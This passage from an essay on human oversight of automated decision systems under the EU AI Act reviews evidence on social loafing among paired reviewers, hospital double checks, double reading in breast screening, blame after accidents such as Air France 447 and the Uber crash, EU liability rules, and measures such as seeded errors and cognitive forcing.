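The walls kept the partners from seeing and copying each other's verdicts, yet they still checked less individually than the solo participants. This matters for Article 14(5) because it suggests that a rule keeping the two verdicts apart does not by itself prevent social loafing. But together the pair did check 13 more diagnoses than the solo participants, and a study this small could easily have missed a modest benefit. The automation also never failed during the experiment, so the study measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

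Other experiments in the series did include failures. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, divided 46 people into three groups. Those who shared the monitoring checked less than those working alone and missed more failures. A third group also shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards, which reduced the loafing.

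*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reported two larger tests of the same idea. People who shared the task and expected only the team to be evaluated found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, each performed about as well as someone working alone, and the pair did better than one person.

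A fall of 25% would not normally cancel the advantage of having two people. If the partners' misses were independent, people working alone would have to find at least about 89% of the failures for the advantage to disappear. Either the solo participants were very good, partners tended to overlook the same failures, or the gain was too small for the experiments to detect.

The feedback result is the most useful in the series because it shows that changing the instructions, which takes almost no effort, can turn the same kind of pair from worthless to valuable. But the participants were only promised feedback, and only for a single session. Reviewers who are told every month that their work will be evaluated, but never get an evaluation, would presumably stop believing it.

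### Checking after someone else

In many offices the two checks happen one after the other, and the second checker knows that someone has already looked. Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied this arrangement with quality checks on chemical products. As participants learned that the first checker was almost never wrong, they checked less often. They then missed more of the defects that the first checker had overlooked than people who checked alone did.

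A second checker may have a sensible reason to make less effort. If an excellent colleague has already checked a product, another check rarely finds anything, and the person's time may be better spent elsewhere. But an organisation pays for a second check to catch the rare errors that the first one misses. The organisation may also feel safer after adding a second check, and so take less care over the quality of the first.

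With AI, the machine is effectively the first checker. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people make less effort when their partner is a robot. Forty-two students inspected 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, with its findings marked in red. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the images, then missed five in the last quarter.

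People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for people working after the robot. Both groups uncovered about the same area of each board, spent about the same time on it, and reported working hard and feeling responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people working with the robot looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw.

If that is right, poor checking will be hard to detect from time stamps. A review lasting 1.2 seconds cannot be genuine, but one lasting eleven seconds, the average in the last part of this experiment, may or may not be. The evidence is not strong, though, because the difference in detection would not have reached the usual threshold for significance on a two-sided test. The difference could also be due to practice, since people working alone had spent three quarters of the session finding unmarked defects.

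It is also debatable whether this is social loafing. Someone who relaxes because a machine has caught 72 defects in a row may be judging the machine to be reliable rather than leaving the work to a teammate. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, use the term "algorithmic loafing" for people who follow a machine's recommendations because they are reluctant to analyse them. Their review proposes how this could happen, and the behaviour is hard to distinguish from ordinary automation bias. The consequence for Article 14(5) is the same under either name. Both guards see a match that the software has already made, so both may start by assuming it is right, which would make their mistakes more correlated.

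### Double checks on hospital wards

Nurses have double-checked high-risk medicines for decades, so hospitals can show how a two-person rule works once people are used to it. *Double Check on Double Checks*, a 2019 article by Patient Safety Solutions, explains that in an independent double check, two qualified people must assess the question separately and compare conclusions only when both have finished. The check is not independent if one nurse holds up a syringe and asks a colleague to confirm that it contains five millilitres, because the colleague has been told what answer to expect.

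Nurses seem almost never to check each other's work independently. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024) describes a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues of mandatory double checks. Nurses complied with the rule over 90% of the time, so an audit of signatures would have rated the hospital highly, but only 1% of the checks were truly independent. The researchers found no link between double-checking and fewer errors.

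In another study, a children's intensive care unit replaced independent double checks with single checks for high-risk medicines. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the number of reported medication events did not change. The share of nurses who favoured single checking rose from 59% to 94%. Reported events are an imperfect measure because unnoticed mistakes go unreported, and a second nurse might notice more mistakes. But if the double checks had prevented many serious errors, removing them should have had some visible effect.

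Results from other industries are no more encouraging. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) is a review of quantitative studies outside healthcare. It found only nine, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Most of the studies were of only fair quality, and they probably include some of the experiments described above, so the review doesn't add nine independent pieces of evidence. The review does show that little research supports a safety practice many industries take for granted.

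### Where a second look finds more

The best counterexample is breast screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram in many European countries. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2018) analysed a year of records for about 805,000 women in England. The second reader caught 627 cancers that the first had missed, about 9% of the 7,055 that the program detected. These cancers tended to be smaller and less aggressive than the others, so finding them may have saved fewer lives than the percentage suggests.

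Screening also handles disagreement better than Article 14(5) does. The first reader alone would have called back 4.8% of the women for further tests, and calling back everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.2%. Instead, the clinics reconsidered the cases in which the readers disagreed, a step known as arbitration, and called back 4.1%. Double reading with arbitration found more cancers than the first reader alone would have, while calling back fewer women.

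The shopping centre could do something similar by sending split decisions to a third guard. If the guards make mistakes independently at the error rates used earlier, this would confirm about 10% of false matches and reject 3% of true ones, both lower than for a single guard. The Act seems to allow this, because it requires at least two people to confirm a match but does not require everyone who checks it to agree.

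However, two radiologists are not necessarily the best pair. In the Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than the standard two readers did, while doing less reading. Two people with the same training are more likely to overlook the same things than a person and a machine are.

Independent verification can catch errors in fingerprint examination, but not all of them. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Five examiners wrongly declared that two prints came from the same person. The researchers compared each examiner's decisions with those of others who had judged the same pairs. This exposed all the false matches and most of the cases in which an examiner had wrongly ruled out a true match. The comparison imitated blind verification,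 in which the verifier does not know the first examiner's conclusion. However, the test produced very few false matches, and the examiners knew they were taking part in research.

After the Madrid train bombings in 2004, an FBI computer search produced a list of people whose fingerprints resembled one found on a bag of detonators. An examiner matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and two more people at the FBI confirmed the match. The authorities held Mayfield for two weeks. An examiner appointed by the court also agreed with the match. The Spanish police then identified the print as another man's.

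The people who verified the match at the FBI knew what their colleague had concluded, so agreement among the three was much weaker evidence than three independent judgements would have been. The two prints were also unusually similar, because the computer had searched a huge database for the closest resemblance, so an examiner who didn't know the earlier conclusion might have made the same mistake. Face recognition has this problem too, and it gets worse as watchlists grow, because a larger list is more likely to include someone who closely resembles the person being checked.

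### Making the second check count

Hiding the first checker's verdict from the second is the easiest improvement, and the evidence for it is reasonably good. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains, and checking independently was more accurate than checking together. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) found that a Dutch breast screening program detected a larger share of cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. In the shopping centre, the software would show each guard the match separately and reveal the other guard's verdict only after both had decided.

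The guards also need to be individually accountable, because the partners in the Berlin experiments made less effort even with a wall between them. If the logs that *Recital 73* mentions record which guard confirmed which match, the centre can find out who confirms the most false ones, at least among cases where the guards stopped the person and found it was someone else. To learn which guards reject true matches, the centre would also have to plant cases with known answers among the real ones.

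The case for giving the two people different information rests more on reasoning than on direct tests. It follows from the formula, because people who look at different evidence are less likely to make the same mistakes. The child abuse screeners in Allegheny County, for example, could resist wrong scores because they knew what the caller had said. One guard might compare the camera image with the watchlist photo while the other sees the woman in person. Or the other guard could receive the camera image with six similar photos, without knowing which one the software had chosen, and pick the matching face or none. If that guard picked a different photo, it would reveal a weak match without the guard having to contradict anyone.

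An organisation also has to consider whether a second salary would be better spent on giving the first reviewer more time. Most of these experiments gave each partner as much time as a person working alone, so the pair cost twice as much. For the recruiter with 300 applications, adding a colleague who also spends twenty seconds on each one costs the same as letting the recruiter spend forty. If neither has time to read the CV, both will miss what is in it, so an employer should give the first reviewer enough time before hiring a second.

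## Who is blamed when oversight fails

When a reviewer misses an error and someone is harmed, the reviewer is easy to blame because catching errors was their job and their name is on the decision. But the people who built the system, bought it or set the reviewer's workload may have had more influence over the result.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over what happened. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to absorb the force and protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the operator's expense.

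The argument has three premises:

1. Automation leaves the operator with limited control.
2. The operator's formal role still implies that they are in control.
3. When something goes wrong, people assign blame according to the role and not the control.

In the United States, a federal regulation makes an aircraft's pilot in command "directly responsible" for it, and the wording stayed the same for decades while autopilots took over most of the flying. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the pilot then fails to cope, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

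Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer, and does not oppose it. The paper is mainly about press coverage and public opinion in the United States, so it does not show whether courts assign blame in the same way.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a fault in the water system made a reactor shut down automatically. A valve opened to release pressure but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace the water because workers had left another valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core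 melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found deeper problems at the plant, but still wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. That may well be true, since the pumps had started by themselves and the operators turned them off. But the designers had made that mistake much more likely by giving the operators misleading information and a switch to turn the pumps off. Elish observes that "human error" in such accounts generally means the operator's error, not the designer's.

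Thirty years later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the Airbus by hand. One of them raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. It was then at such a steep angle that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall, but whenever one of them did, the readings became valid and the warning started again, which made the right action seem wrong. The pilots also couldn't feel each other's movements through the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

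French investigators listed several causes of the Air France Flight 447 crash, including poor training and how the aircraft's systems gave feedback, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus and Air France also blamed the pilots, and a French court acquitted both companies in 2023.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the "causal chain" within which the pilots acted, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The court expressly rejected the defence that only the pilots' mistakes caused the crash, according to *Les fautes retenues* (2026), its summary of the companies' faults. It found that Airbus should have displayed a message explaining the failure within seconds, introduced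 a stall recovery procedure before the accident, and warned airlines properly about the sensors. Air France had not trained its crews for this failure, although they had reported repeated incidents in 2008 and 2009. Most of these faults are failures to give a human supervisor adequate information or training, which Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act are also meant to prevent.

This judgment is evidence against the third premise, at least as a general rule. The court looked beyond the pilots' role to the companies that had shaped their situation. In its own summary, it describes each fault as an indirect but certain contribution to the situation that led to the deaths. This is more careful than the wording AFP quotes from the court, which calls the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and sounds as though the pilots' actions made no difference.

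But it took the courts almost seventeen years to reach this result. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019 and appeal judges revived it in 2021, according to a timeline from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). The court fined each company €225,000, the legal maximum, which is less than €1,000 for each person who died. Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to France's highest court, so the convictions aren't final. The pilots died in the crash, so nobody can tell how the court would have divided the blame if one of them had also been on trial.

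### A safety driver and a Tesla driver

The first fatal crash of a self-driving test car happened in March 2018, when an Uber vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a video on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had not designed it to expect people to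 cross outside a crosswalk. When the software calculated, 1.2 seconds before impact, that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay to avoid hard braking after false alarms and to let the driver take over. The company had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The first premise is weaker here than at Three Mile Island, because Vasquez could see the road and had a working brake. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause, but also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had done too little to manage the risk. Uber filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

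The criminal case was only against Vasquez. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) reviewed the evidence because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but referred Vasquez to the police for more investigation (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*). Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, 2023, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*). The crash also led Uber to settle with Herzberg's family and close its testing programme in Arizona (Meyer, 2019).

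Vasquez deserved some blame, because watching a video instead of the road is a serious failure even if Uber should have foreseen it. The case supports Elish in a narrower way, since Vasquez's and Uber's failures together caused a death and only Vasquez got a criminal record.

A civil jury divided the fault after another crash. In 2019 a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver had his foot on the accelerator and was looking for his dropped phone. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. In August 2025 the jury assigned him two thirds of the fault and Tesla one third. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

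The jurors assigned most of the fault to the person nearest the failure, as Elish would predict, but the verdict did little to protect the company. Elish had already noted that Tesla sent mixed messages in 2015, when its chief executive, Elon Musk, described a steering feature as "almost to the point where you can take your hands off" but insisted that drivers keep their hands on the wheel.

### How people divide blame between a human and a machine

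In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. In some versions, one driver was a human and the other was a machine. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less.

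In a typical oversight failure, the software produces a wrong output and the reviewer fails to correct it, so both have made mistakes. If people judge benefits officials as they judge drivers, they will pay too little attention to what was wrong with the software. But the participants in the driving study were thinking about single car crashes, and they might well judge a system more harshly if it wrongly refused thousands of claims.

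Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. The machine indicated to its operators that it had not delivered a dose when it had. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and *The New York Times* blamed a computer mistake. Operators may therefore face the most blame when an accident makes news immediately and everyone can see what they did.

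Many wrong decisions about benefits come to light slowly, as the Therac-25 radiation machine's overdoses did, whereas a plane crash is obvious immediately. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal led the cabinet to resign, so an official who approves a system's wrong outputs will not always become the scapegoat.

### How a reviewer can shield an organisation

After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the technology all blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed. According to Green, the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

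The investigation was poor. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. A reviewer who caught 90% of its false matches and accepted all the true ones would still confirm about ten false matches and four true ones out of every 100, so most of the people identified would be the wrong people. Better investigators might have prevented this arrest, but even a very good reviewer could not have made the matches trustworthy.

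Green argues more broadly that laws requiring oversight encourage this kind of evasion. An organisation can claim that its software is better than its staff, then point to those staff as the safeguard when anyone objects. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs what help job seekers receive. When the public raised concerns, the service described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

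The Wisconsin Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Loomis*, upholding the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. Green replies that if judges may use a score only when it makes no difference, the score is pointless. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and in that case the court should have examined whether it was accurate enough.

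Green also argues that oversight policies would make agency leaders less accountable even if reviewers were reliable. This is less convincing, because a reliable reviewer would protect people and the law could still hold the agency responsible for the remaining errors. The argument is strongest against rules like Article 22 of the GDPR and weaker against the AI Act, under which providers and deployers keep their own duties even if they add a reviewer.

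Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a related complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. A person controlling a robot remotely is in a real loop, because they receive information and send instructions back. Systems that make decisions about people usually have no such loop, so the phrase can suggest more control than anyone has. Wilson and colleagues sensibly advise asking what effect the human has and whether there is any evidence of it. They do not measure how often organisations make empty claims, but they propose surveys and workplace observation to find out what reviewers do.

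### When naming a person helps

A defender of oversight could reply that without a named person, nobody would answer for a decision. Programmers, suppliers and managers each contribute a little to what a system does, and each can blame the others. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands". A named reviewer can at least explain the decision, and may check it more carefully because they expect to have to explain it. The experiments on shared monitoring support this, since people made more effort when they expected feedback on their own performance.

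Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot be. The disagreement is over which people to blame, and blaming a reviewer is fair only if they have enough power over the decision. The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes four conditions, which appear in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). The person needs access to the relevant information, an understanding of how the system works, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. These overlap with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight.

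Even if the recruiter with 300 applicants met all four, they could only correct decisions about individual applicants, not make the employer replace faulty software or hire more staff. A law that makes one person answerable for the whole system should name someone who can suspend that system, such as the head of recruitment, and give reviewers a way to report problems to that person.

Responsibility without power can also make decisions worse. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, writes that social workers who use predictive software face blame for ignoring the data if they override it and a tragedy follows, and for discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates. This gives them a reason to choose what will be easiest to defend later, which may not be best for the family. The Polish job centre clerks, who feared having to justify an override, seem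 to have reacted this way.

### Who pays under EU law

Blame matters to the injured person partly because it can determine who compensates them. Botero Arcila, in *AI liability in Europe*, gives the example of someone who suffers discrimination from an AI tool that an HR professional was supervising. The developer, the company that bought the software and the HR professional's employer are all possible defendants.

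In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help injured people prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. But Wilson and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, note that it excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to claim they had a human in the loop. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. That removed the incentive, but it also left injured people without the proposed help with evidence, so they depend on each country's fault rules.

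The revised Product Liability Directive did become law. Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It explicitly covers software, so a patient injured by defective diagnostic software can claim from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The patient must still prove that the software was defective and caused the injury. Htin explains that a court must presume the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

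Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes a victim because a third party, such as a human reviewer, also made a mistake. If the software misses a tumour and a doctor fails to notice, the manufacturer owes the patient full compensation, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital. In Florida, by contrast, the Tesla driver's share of the fault reduced the compensation that Tesla had to pay. Even under the European rule, a manufacturer may owe less when the injured person was also at fault, so drivers who are hurt while supervising their own cars can still bear part of the cost of the car's failure.

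The directive also does little for many of the people oversight laws are meant to protect. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. A wrongly rejected job applicant would usually have to rely on other laws, including those that require proof of fault.

Silva Urdaneta compares these fault rules in Spain and France, and proposes tying an operator's fault to the control they really had and whether they used it. Under this test, Vasquez would probably be at fault because she could see the road and brake, but Uber might be too. The operators at Three Mile Island would have a much better defence because they lacked accurate information.

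To establish liability, a claimant would have to show both that oversight was poor and that this caused the harm. Causation is hard to prove when even a careful reviewer might have missed the error. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, courts could sometimes compensate people for the lost chance of avoiding the harm instead. For example, if a careful recruiter would have caught the mistake 30% of the time, an applicant who lost €10,000 might receive €3,000.

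Showing that the recruiter had no real control would not automatically make the employer or the software company liable. Courts would have to ask who controlled the conditions that led to the mistake. If the recruiter missed it because they had twenty seconds per application, the employer probably controlled those conditions. If the ranking hid information the recruiter needed, the software company more likely did. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that the law should distinguish between types of oversight arrangement, because many of their failures are outside the human's control.

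The applicant would struggle to prove any of this, since the employer and the provider hold most of the records. Htin suggests presuming that a developer was negligent when its AI causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer shows that it followed a recognised process for managing risk. This would help applicants who cannot inspect the software. But a developer could escape liability by following a standard with few requirements for human oversight, and the presumption would not help applicants find out how long the employer gave its recruiter to read a CV.

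## Measures meant to make reviewers more effective

Blaming someone after a failure does not undo the harm, so researchers have looked for ways to help reviewers catch more errors. Any such measure can also lead reviewers to reject correct outputs, but many experiments testing these measures count only the errors reviewers catch.

### Warnings and experience of failure

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers about automation bias. Skitka's team tried this in the flight simulations that compared crews with people working alone. The researchers told a third of the students that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and another third that they had to. They also told the remaining third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared on screen with every instruction.

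Students who had heard about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions. Those who were free to check followed 3.84, and those ordered to check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. The specific warning therefore helped with this kind of error, though students who received it still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. Nothing reduced omission errors. The on-screen "Verify" prompt, the easiest measure for a software company to add, had no measurable effect. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is consistent with their reducing it somewhat.

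Letting people experience an automated system's failures seems to work better than only warning them that it can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 23 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

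When the aid first missed a fault during the test, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one failure what the second had learned in training, but in a benefits office that first failure would affect a real claimant.

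The groups were tiny, and the training had a narrow effect. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students acted on it, with almost no difference between the groups. The team had found the reverse in earlier work, where people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful while the aid was silent. A recruiter who has practised on good applicants ranked too low may therefore be no better at noticing a bad one ranked first.

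Even thorough checking sometimes fails. Of the students who acted on the wrong diagnosis, a fifth had opened every reading needed to disprove it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that some people look at contradictory information without taking it in, while others take it in and discount it. They also report that in a study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), failures during training again made people check more carefully, and 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

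### Accountability and incentives

In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer omission and commission errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Those whose decision aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but there was no such difference among students who were held accountable.

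The evidence on professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make airline pilots feel accountable in simulated flights, with no significant effect. Regardless of that attempt, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. Conscientious pilots may also both feel more accountable and check more, in which case the feeling itself may not improve their work.

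Rewards may also help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that changing people's incentives significantly reduced their overreliance on AI advice and improved the joint performance of person and AI. It attributes overreliance partly to arrangements that give people too little reason to think for themselves.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments on AI explanations, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine that found it recruited online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate how readily professionals defer to AI. But the experts also knew more, so the comparison can't show that motivation caused the difference.

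Professional reviewers also have stakes in their decisions, and these can discourage accurate review, as Robodebt's volume targets did. An employer that wants accurate review has to measure accuracy and drop targets that discourage it. It should probably also ask reviewers to explain how they reached a decision, rather than judge them only on the result, because people who worry about results can become defensive and think less carefully.

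### Judging before seeing the output

Cognitive forcing can mean making people judge a case before they see the AI's advice, or making them wait for it. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes.

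Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment either. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs.

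Cognitive forcing also takes time, which the experts in Faas and colleagues' study lacked when they tried to mark every answer themselves. Another option is to hide the output from reviewers, as DWP does with its fraud score. This is practical when software only selects cases for review, but it can't work for a recruiter whose employer bought the software for its ranking.

### Explanations and confidence scores

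Explanations often make an AI's output more persuasive, though they are meant to expose bad reasons behind bad outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Decisions were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

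Clinicians can also be misled by wrong recommendations, even when these come with explanations. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

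In five experiments with 731 participants by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task unaided, according to *AI Watchdog*'s summary. For example, if a fraud model flags a claim because four other claimants use the same bank account, an official can look that up in a minute and may discover that the account belongs to a hostel. If the explanation is instead that "income pattern" added 0.31 to the score, the official cannot check it.

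The second explanation may not be true. Sánchez points out that many tools produce explanations after the prediction, as approximations of what the model did. Small changes to the input can alter these explanations, and two tools may give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Simple models that people can read directly avoid this problem. The EDPS notes that many scholars recommend them for high-stakes decisions, though a readable model can still be wrong.

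Confidence scores are quicker to read than explanations and can show a reviewer where to look. They help only if they are accurate, because high scores on a system's worst mistakes will lead reviewers away from them.

Reviewers also need an easy way to act on their doubts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. If approving a refusal takes one click and overturning it takes a form, the software company has given reviewers a reason to approve it. Requiring a short written reason for either decision would remove the difference in effort, but it would add work.

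### Seeded errors

People tend to miss rare targets, which is a serious problem in airport security because real bombs almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners find out at once whether they caught the fake weapon. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who catch too few, and those screeners must pass a test before returning to work.

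In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the principle with students looking for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary images. The researchers added 50 images with known targets to 150 ordinary ones. Students found 74.4% of the targets in the ordinary images, compared with 68.7% without the added images. False alarms stayed below 2%, so the students had not simply become more willing to report a target.

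The gain was modest and depended on what the researchers seeded. In another of the four experiments, all the seeded targets were the same letter, and students got no better at finding the other target letter. Eye tracking suggested that seeding directs people's gaze towards things that resemble the seeded targets. An agency that seeds only forged payslips may therefore train its officials to look for those rather than for other problems.

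Seeded errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images to be flawed or implausible, such as one showing a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to spot bad editing, their scores will rise without any improvement in how well they detect real threats.

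Testing reviewers by deliberately inserting mistakes into an AI system's output is still mostly a proposal. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests doing this to find out who fails to report the mistakes. It works through a hypothetical military example and warns against running that drill in a real operation. A benefits agency would similarly need to use invented claimants or have a way to stop a planted refusal from reaching a real one.

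The extra work could be small. If ranking software misjudges three of 300 applicants, adding 15 invented applications with known errors would raise the share of errors from 1% to almost 6%. Reviewing them at twenty seconds each would take the recruiter five minutes. But a wrongly ranked CV is much harder to recognise than a T among Ls, and a recruiter who starts to expect errors might also overturn more correct rankings. The low rate of false alarms in Becker and colleagues' experiments may therefore not carry over.

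### Fewer cases, or only the uncertain ones

The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time and notes that the amount depends on the decision. For example, deciding whether a photo shows an offence takes longer than confirming that it shows someone driving. Few experiments have tested how many cases a reviewer can handle before accuracy suffers, so any specific limit would have to come from timing careful reviews of the particular system.

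A minimum time per case is easier to enforce than a caseload limit, but reviewers can let the time pass without examining the case. Becker and colleagues report that, in visual search, making people pause before they could answer did not stop them from missing rare targets.

Sending people only the cases where the software is uncertain would give them more time for each. If a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors and wrongly reverses 5% of correct outputs would fix 30 cases but spoil 45. If the 200 least certain outputs contain 60 of the errors, and the reviewer checks only those, they would fix 18 cases and spoil seven, raising accuracy from 90% to 91.1%. They would also have five times as long for each case. If that let them catch half the errors in those 200 outputs, they would fix 30 cases, as many as when they checked all 1,000, and still spoil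 only seven.

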